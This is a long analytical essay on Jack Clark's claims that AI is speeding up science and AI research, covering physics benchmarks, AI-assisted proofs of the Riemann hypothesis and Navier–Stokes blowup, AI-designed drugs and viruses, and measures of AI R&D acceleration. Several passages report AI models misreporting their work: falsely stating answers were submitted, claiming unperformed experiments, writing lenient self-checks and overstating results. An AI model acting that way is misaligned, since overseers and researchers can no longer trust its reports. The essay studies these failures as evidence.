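The economist Alex Tabarrok drew a bolder conclusion in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026), writing that the AI's answers had become the "ground truth for testing the experts". That goes too far, because although Astra showed the experts where to look, the organizers changed the answer key only after the experts had redone their work. For a working physicist, a tool that finds errors in finished calculations may be more useful than one that scores another point on a benchmark.

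### Set problems and research

Raju told Kagan-Kans that TheoPhysEval would not have a second version. His contributors had already sent the hardest problems they could, and the next step up is open research, which "is not an evaluation" in the ordinary sense because nobody has the answers.

Chandra and colleagues explain why a near-perfect score does not make Astra a near-perfect physicist. Physicists build theories of the world, decide what is worth asking about them, and turn those questions into calculations. The benchmark begins after these steps, and in the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at them. When a problem is too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is still interesting, but agents rarely do this. When asked to propose new problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues had not measured any of this and acknowledge that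 others may have had different experiences. They also note that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite their skill at calculation.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. Their ability therefore extends beyond calculation to study design, which is a large part of research.

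Clark moved directly from the three scores to "true frontier science" and the creativity it requires, without making this distinction. An agent can score 98 percent on TheoPhysEval without choosing a question or deciding whether to trust an instrument.

### A simulator with missing physics

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, presents a benchmark built around that last skill. The benchmark gives agents a routine laboratory job: heat one side of a plate, record how its temperature changes, and work out how well the material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. An agent receives data from one experiment and can design four more. It also has a simulator of heat flow, which it fits to the data to estimate the three properties.

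In many of the tasks, the simulator is wrong and the agent isn't told. The plate may contain a glued joint that the simulator leaves out, or its conductivity may change with temperature although the simulator treats it as constant. The fit can still look excellent and give the wrong conductivity. The researchers know the "real" plate's true properties exactly because it is itself a more detailed simulation. About 30 percent of the tasks have no flaw, so an agent can't succeed by always distrusting the simulator.

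For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95 percent sure contains the true value. The score is the width of the range plus, if the range leaves out the true value, 40 times the size of the miss, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, and a range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60. A range of 1.15 to 1.25 is narrow but leaves out the true value, so it scores 8.66.

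Most models handled the ordinary traps, such as a simulator running at too coarse a resolution, but their performance differed when the simulator lacked some of the physics. The table shows how often their ranges contained the true value in those cases. An agent that judges its own uncertainty correctly would score about 95 percent.

| Model | Default reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
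|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | not tested separately |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5, which held the record on Humanity's Last Exam, was wrong more than a third of the time at its default setting despite reporting 95 percent confidence. In one task, the conductivity rose with temperature. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment, which raised the conductivity it was trying to measure. It reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75, but the true value at room temperature was 0.70. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where the simulator's assumption nearly held, and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus already had enough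 data to do better, since a straight line through its own two fits would have given 0.71.

Astra and Fable 5.2 succeeded by designing experiments for which the faulty simulator was good enough. They often identified the missing physics too, but this was not essential, since Astra's ranges contained the truth 82 percent of the time even when it had not identified it. Telling the three Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges changed nothing. Telling them Astra's strategy moved their estimates closer to the truth, but they also narrowed their ranges, which therefore missed the truth almost as often as before.

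More reasoning helped these models a great deal, but older and open-weight models gained almost nothing from it. Opus got close to Astra's results when it wrote 14 to 23 times as much text per task. However, in 33 of its 198 runs at the highest setting, Opus reached the limit on the text it could process and never submitted an answer. In 16 of those 33 runs, it falsely stated that it had submitted one.

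These results are encouraging for Clark's view, since two models handled a problem that misleads careless experimenters. They also show how a high score can mislead. On every task with missing physics, Astra and the current Claude models correctly predicted the outcome of an experiment they had not run. A benchmark that graded only predictions would have given Opus a perfect score, although the material properties it reported were often wrong. The tasks also test only one part of research, in one kind of experiment. Weston and colleagues chose the question and supplied the equipment, and they have not yet tested people on the same tasks.

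### A test that no model has passed

Clark told his audience that they would find steep increases in any part of science they checked. But on at least one benchmark, every frontier model still scores zero. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Nine AI agents then did the research on computers and wrote it up. The agents knew the conditions and had no time limit.

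None of the 135 papers met all the criteria. The researchers failed 114 on integrity, most often because the paper did not match its own code or gave numbers that contradicted the records. In 68 cases, an agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, followed by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Opus 5.5 with 4. The other six agents failed it on every paper.

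Many of the failures look more like poor checking than deceit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the model that did so well at Livermore, planned to test four methods at two settings each but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for completeness based on the faulty schedule, so the program reported that all 41 runs had finished even though four planned experiments were never run. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient checking in 58 of the 64 runs they inspected by hand.

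The zero is partly due to strict marking, because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. Astra met 98 percent of the integrity conditions and 84 percent of the others. When Lee and colleagues required only 90 percent of the scientists' conditions for success, 4 of Astra's 15 papers passed. Astra also judged the papers, which is a reason to doubt its lead over the other agents but not the overall result, since it failed all of its own papers.

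The benchmark does not quite refute Clark, because he said that scores were increasing, not that they were high. Claude Opus 5 met 60 percent of the integrity conditions and 67 percent of the scientists' other conditions. Its successor, Opus 5.5, met 90 percent and 80 percent. Clark advised looking up tests like this one, which shows the improvement he described but also includes 135 papers that fell short of what the scientists had asked for.

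## Discoveries made with AI in mathematics, biology and the laboratory

The research problems on Clark's list are better evidence than benchmark questions because nobody knew the answers before AI systems worked on them. In mathematics, Clark named the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematical evidence was already strong in October and has become much stronger since. The AI-designed viruses and drugs he mentioned are promising, but most have not yet gone through the most important tests.

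Many of the mathematical results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A person or an AI system writes out every definition and step, and a program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how elegant it is. People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

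### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density (set to 1 here) with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

The left side is the acceleration of a moving bit of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction within the fluid, and any outside force f, such as gravity. The second equation keeps the volume of each bit of fluid constant. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. If it does not, the fluid can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

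OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a blowup in a fluid that starts at rest. A smooth force acts on the fluid, which forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. The speed at the center goes to infinity while the total energy stays finite.

It is easy to write down a fluid flow that blows up if any force is allowed. One can choose a velocity that goes to infinity and use the equation to calculate the force it would need, but that force will normally be infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, the acceleration, pressure and friction terms all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

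About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, which is more than the prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

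OpenAI's staff steered the search but did not tell the agents how to prove the theorem. They chose the problem and asked some groups of agents to prove smoothness and others to find a blowup. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours by finding a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used the coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas from group to group.

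The agents also built on an unusual human strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing blowups out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, but with a force that was not smooth. The remaining step was to find a cascade of layers that kept the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two Spanish mathematicians the heroes of the story. Clark told the IMF that AI systems had supplied "core insights" in many of the mathematical cases. In this case, AI completed the hard last step of a strategy that people had devised.

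The problem is among the most famous in science, but its solution may add nothing to GDP. The result has no immediate practical use, since real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast.

Mathematicians disagree about who deserves the credit. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released results on related problems he had obtained with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and by August 22 they had a proof, checked in Lean, that solutions to the Euler equations with an outside force can blow up. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that the pair were using a particular method.

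OpenAI acknowledges that a rumor that Millennium problems had been solved prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It offered to announce the results jointly with the pair and recognized their priority on the forced Euler problem. OpenAI also wrote that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) reported a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts to OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

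The rumor alone may explain the timing. A company that hears a famous problem has been solved learns that it may be worth spending millions of dollars on similar ones, even if it learns nothing about the method. But only OpenAI can inspect its training data and logs, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider problem of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work. The dispute does little to weaken Clark's case, because both teams relied heavily on AI.

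### The Jacobian conjecture and the Erdős problems

The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is about maps that send each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first.

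On July 20, 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample on X. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check in a few minutes that the three points have the same image, although mathematicians had failed to find such an example for 87 years.

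Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Several mathematicians also verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem and Anthropic's Claude Fable with working on it during the World Cup final. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist in London, said it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role, which remained true for about seven weeks.

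Erdős left more than a thousand problems, some famous and some that few people had ever tried, so the number AI has solved means little without knowing which ones. In May 2026, an OpenAI model produced one of the more important results by disproving an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in combinatorial geometry, the study of how points and shapes can be arranged. Fortune (2026) listed it among the first in a rapid series of solutions. The same month, Tsoukalas and colleagues described an agent that solved nine open Erdős problems. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) explains that a language model proposed proof strategies and the proof checker Lean checked each step. Lean rejects wrong steps, which addresses the models' tendency to produce confident but wrong arguments.

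By June, 16 researchers from 15 universities had published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which called for rules on transparency, attribution and peer review. AI results in mathematics then began to come faster. On October 6, eleven days before Clark's lecture, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, ran a headline about a "deluge of 377 OpenAI proofs".

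### What AI has proved since the lecture

On November 20 Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. It was widely regarded as the most important open problem in mathematics, and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann found that the places where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. He conjectured that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has a real part of 1/2. Alpöge's proof also covers a larger family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

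AI systems had been getting closer for months. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant zeros satisfy it, up from the previous record of 41.6 percent. By mid-October AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros all lie at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1.

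Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have written in total, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Nobody could have refereed it by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified the proof on four grounds:

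- The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

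*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker took 28 minutes to check the proof and another took just over three minutes, on machines running dozens of processes in parallel. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic tool helped to check Anthropic's own result. This hardly matters, because he published the files and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work.

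The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Their heavily AI-assisted proof shows that a fluid can blow up without an external force, a question OpenAI's proof had left open. Terence Tao noted in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026) that their proof, like OpenAI's, has a version that a computer can check.

Four days later OpenAI released results in linear programming, the mathematics of getting the most out of limited resources, such as trucks or factory hours, when every cost and constraint is proportional. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, described them in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026). One result is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Researchers had sought such a "strongly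 polynomial" algorithm for decades. Industry already solves huge linear programs with other methods, so the new algorithm may matter more to theory than to practice.

In early December OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The ordinary four-dimensional sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from the center of five-dimensional space. A space has the same topology as this sphere if the two can be matched continuously in both directions. The conjecture held that any smooth space with this topology can also be matched with the sphere smoothly in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³. The function is smooth and has a continuous inverse, the cube root, but the inverse is not smooth at zero, where its graph is vertical. A disproof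 has to show that, for some space with the sphere's topology, every possible matching fails to be smooth in both directions.

OpenAI's unnamed internal model proved that this happens for at least one "exotic" sphere, and Lean accepted the proof. The six accompanying papers go further and argue, for example, that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. The Lean proof does not cover those results, and specialists have only begun to read the papers.

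These newer proofs answer a reasonable objection to Clark's examples. In October, a skeptic could say that AI companies had tried many famous problems and publicized the few that happened to suit their systems. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), argued that this objection no longer holds, because for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

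### Understanding machine-made proofs

Clark told the IMF that people now spend time trying to "decode" AI's advances in mathematics. Mathematicians who work on these proofs have described them more harshly. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologized that one of their September papers "can only be described as AI slop". They had planned a more elegant version but published early when word of their progress reached OpenAI. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis but gave up on an "unreadable travesty of slop" that ran to more than 250,000 pages.

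OpenAI's two proofs about the exotic sphere use different methods, and Lean has checked only one of them. The unchecked proof uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison helped to invent as a research mathematician. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted, but noted that this proof had no Lean version, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started a project to formalize it and invited readers to point their own AI systems at it, so specialists are now using AI to check a proof whose ideas they helped to develop.

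The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from, so an argument nobody understands is not a proof. They accept that human proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes, but think such proofs can still serve this purpose, while 17 million flawless lines of code may not.

The Lean code does not yet explain why the hypothesis is true, and many mathematicians care more about the explanation than the answer. But a result can be useful before anyone understands it. For decades mathematicians have published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its version for Dirichlet L-functions. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work only under such an assumption, and that guarantee now holds.

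People can also come to understand an AI proof after it appears. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had unpacked that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. The full Riemann proof is only two weeks old, so it is too early to call it incomprehensible. The 377 proofs in October are better evidence that a backlog is building up.

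### Viruses and drugs

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The team made and tested about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these viruses infected bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, which could eventually help to treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

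Clark said that researchers had used AI to design viruses "from scratch". That slightly overstates it, since the researchers used a well-studied natural virus as the template. They also had to build the viruses to find out which would work, and about 95 percent did not. That success rate is good enough when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs, but it would be far too low if each test took years. The same abilities could help someone design a dangerous virus, which is why Clark asked for strict oversight of this research.

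Rentosertib is one of the clearest examples of an AI-designed drug. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company used AI to identify a protein to target and propose molecules that would block it, and chemists then made and tested the candidates. In a phase 2 trial published in 2025, doctors in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules of the drug for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 milliliters in the placebo group.

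That is encouraging for a disease in which lung function normally declines. But each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped. The trial mainly tested safety. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug, and then nearly four years to get 12 weeks of results from 71 people. Showing that the drug helps patients live longer would require a much larger trial.

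Another drug, the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, has gone further, though it is debatable whether AI designed it. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger developed it together, relying mostly on physics-based simulation with some machine learning. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had beaten a placebo in two phase 3 trials with about 1,800 patients. This result shows that computers can help find a drug that works, but it doesn't show that a frontier model can.

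AI-discovered drugs have a mixed record overall. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, a rate well above the industry average. Only 4 of 10 had passed phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, and that rate is about average. The numbers are small and the drugs come from an earlier generation of AI, but the results are consistent with AI having become good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules while being no better than people at choosing which protein to target to treat a disease.

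### Laboratories that AI can run

Clark gave the IMF no figures for laboratory work, only an anecdote about a physics student in Tokyo who had told him that AI was beginning to be able to do many experiments. A project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 provides better evidence. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to find cheaper ways to make a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, the robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. In six rounds, the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making the protein by 40 percent compared with the best earlier method.

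People chose the goal, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and looked after the equipment. They also chose a task that suits a machine, because the protein glows and an instrument can immediately measure how much of it a mixture has produced. The team demonstrated the savings for only one protein. Still, people could not easily have mixed and tested 36,000 recipes by hand.

In 2023 an earlier robotic laboratory, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, reported making 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the software had misinterpreted X-ray measurements and misidentified known compounds as new. The Berkeley team defended the laboratory's performance, but the dispute lasted far longer than the experiments.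 Faster experiments are of limited use if scientists cannot trust the automated analysis of the results.

### Why mathematics moved first

An AI system that can check its own work quickly can succeed even if most of its attempts are wrong. One agent working on one attempt at a time can make 8,760 attempts in a year if each check takes an hour, but only four if each check requires a 12-week trial. Running many trials at once helps, but each needs its own patients, and nobody can use the results to design a better drug until the 12 weeks are over. The speed of checking also affects training, since developers can train models on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check but not on millions of clinical trials.

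Besides being faster than a clinical trial, a proof checker gives the same result every time, and that result is final once people agree on the statement being proved. A trial gives an estimate for one group of patients over one period, and a drug that looks good in 71 people may fail in 1,000 or turn out to have a rare side effect. Biologists also can't write down everything they would need to know about a human body the way mathematicians can write down their axioms. The rapid success in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that medicine will speed up as much.

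Clark's reply to this was that his examples were not separate advances, because researchers had used "the same single underlying frontier model" for most of them. If one model can prove theorems, write software and plan experiments, better reasoning in mathematics should help elsewhere, and robots can take over more of the physical work. GPT-5's work at Ginkgo supports his argument, because OpenAI had not built the model for biology.

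Clark's biological examples support him less well. Models trained on genomes designed the bacteriophages, and Insilico found rentosertib with its own specialized software. Neither result came from a general-purpose system like Claude or ChatGPT. The examples show that AI is useful in biology, but not that ability in mathematics carries over to biology.

Yudkowsky, reacting to the Riemann proof, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which suggests a better way to predict which fields will follow. Software already fits that description. Parts of chemistry, protein engineering and chip design may be nearly as testable, because researchers can often use a simulation or an instrument to find out within hours or days whether a design works. Research into aging is among the hardest to test, since the only sure way to find out whether a treatment adds ten years to people's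 lives is to wait.

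## From doing science to improving AI

After describing AI's results in science, Clark argued in a few sentences that AI would also get better at AI research. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Breakthroughs at the frontier of science require creativity.
2. AI systems have begun to make such breakthroughs.
3. AI systems must therefore be creative, and their creativity should carry over to many other fields, "including certainly AI research itself".
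4. AI could therefore speed up its own development, with "an explosive effect on innovation".

The AI proofs of 2026 are strong evidence for the second step. The first is less certain, because a machine may be able to prove a theorem without the creativity a person would need. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and asked some of them to prove the opposite of what turned out to be true. Whether that was creativity or search on a huge scale hardly matters in mathematics, where a proof is correct either way. It matters for the third step, because creativity should help with every kind of AI research, while search helps only where a computer can quickly tell good attempts from bad ones. Some AI research is like that, since an engineer can time a piece of code in minutes. But finding out whether a new training method works for a frontier model can take months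 and a large share of a company's computers.

Clark has also argued for the conclusion without assuming that AI can be creative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which he and Marina Favaro published in June 2026, points out that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's frontier models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, AI could speed up its own development without much originality. Replying to an Import AI reader, Clark conceded that the evidence for "big paradigm-shifting insights" from AI was thin, but thought better engineering alone would bring major changes.

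Nobody needs to infer AI's ability at AI research from its ability at mathematics, however, because researchers have tested it directly.

### What recursive self-improvement involves

Some people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any part of the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which the British government body published in November 2026, reserves it for full automation, with no human intervention. Three stages lead up to that:

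- *Coding:* AI writes the code, and people decide what to build and test.
- *Experimenting:* AI designs and runs experiments, and people choose the problem and how to measure success.
- *Directing:* AI decides which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

AI companies have largely reached the coding stage and are partway into the experimenting stage. According to the AI Security Institute, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If AI took over that directing role too, each generation of models would shape the next with little human involvement, which is why Clark wants oversight of AI research done by AI. Even then, an intelligence explosion would not be certain, because each round of improvement could be smaller than the last.

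### Ten times as much code

Clark claims that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code. According to the June paper, which gives a slightly earlier figure, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day to the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

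Lines of code are a poor measure of research. If a person solves a problem in 100 lines and Claude solves it in 300, output has tripled but nobody has learned anything more. People also build things they would not have bothered with before when code is easier to produce. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without Claude nobody would have spent four years on them, so Anthropic did not save four years of work. And in research, code is only a means of finding something out, so its value depends more on the idea it tests than on how much of it there is.

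Measures that come closer to research give smaller numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using its best model with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead looked at how fast the models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speedup to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

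This is the most direct evidence for the last step of Clark's argument. AI seems to be speeding up its own development, though by much less than the figure he gave the IMF might suggest. Ten times as much code could bring just twice the progress if writing code was only one of the things slowing researchers down. Anthropic has found, for example, that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

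Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and some were uncomfortable for the company. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

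OpenAI has published a different measure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labor. In June 2026, the agents' total was still below the human total. The measure has the same weakness as counting lines of code, since it includes time that agents spend on bad ideas.

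### Experiments with a fixed goal

AI does best when people define the goal and a computer can measure progress toward it. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for a faster version that passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the result doesn't mean that a frontier model could be trained 52 times faster.

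Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on a problem from AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale where 0 percent means the strong model ends up no better than its supervisor, and 100 percent means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They came up with every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

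The most careful comparison with people is a benchmark from P-Zero Research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight problems from AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard. The experts and models described each experiment to a separate AI agent, which ran it and reported the results, so they did not have to write code themselves. Each attempt could use a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours, so doing well depended on learning a lot from few experiments.

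The main score compares the computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus and $9,123 for an expert. The best models' scores had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

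The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months since 2023 with no sign of speeding up. So recent models have become much quicker at reaching results that a good expert can reach, but they have not moved beyond those results at the same rate. The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

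Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal doesn't test the first, because it supplies the problems and the scoring. Real research problems seldom come with a scoring program, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the scoring method had not been hidden from the experts.

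They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Every one tuned, combined or modified known methods, and none included a component missing from the existing literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this does not show that people are more inventive. More likely, the problems reward combining known methods well.

### Inventing a method and answering an open question

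Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked models to find a new training technique and compared the gains with those of a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main models tested had seen that method. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not match the human method, even though they already knew about it.

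The standard was high because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had already worked. Most researchers who try to invent a training technique probably do not come up with one as good. The result is evidence against the claim that AI can already replace the people who make such discoveries. But it covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how often AI would succeed over many attempts.

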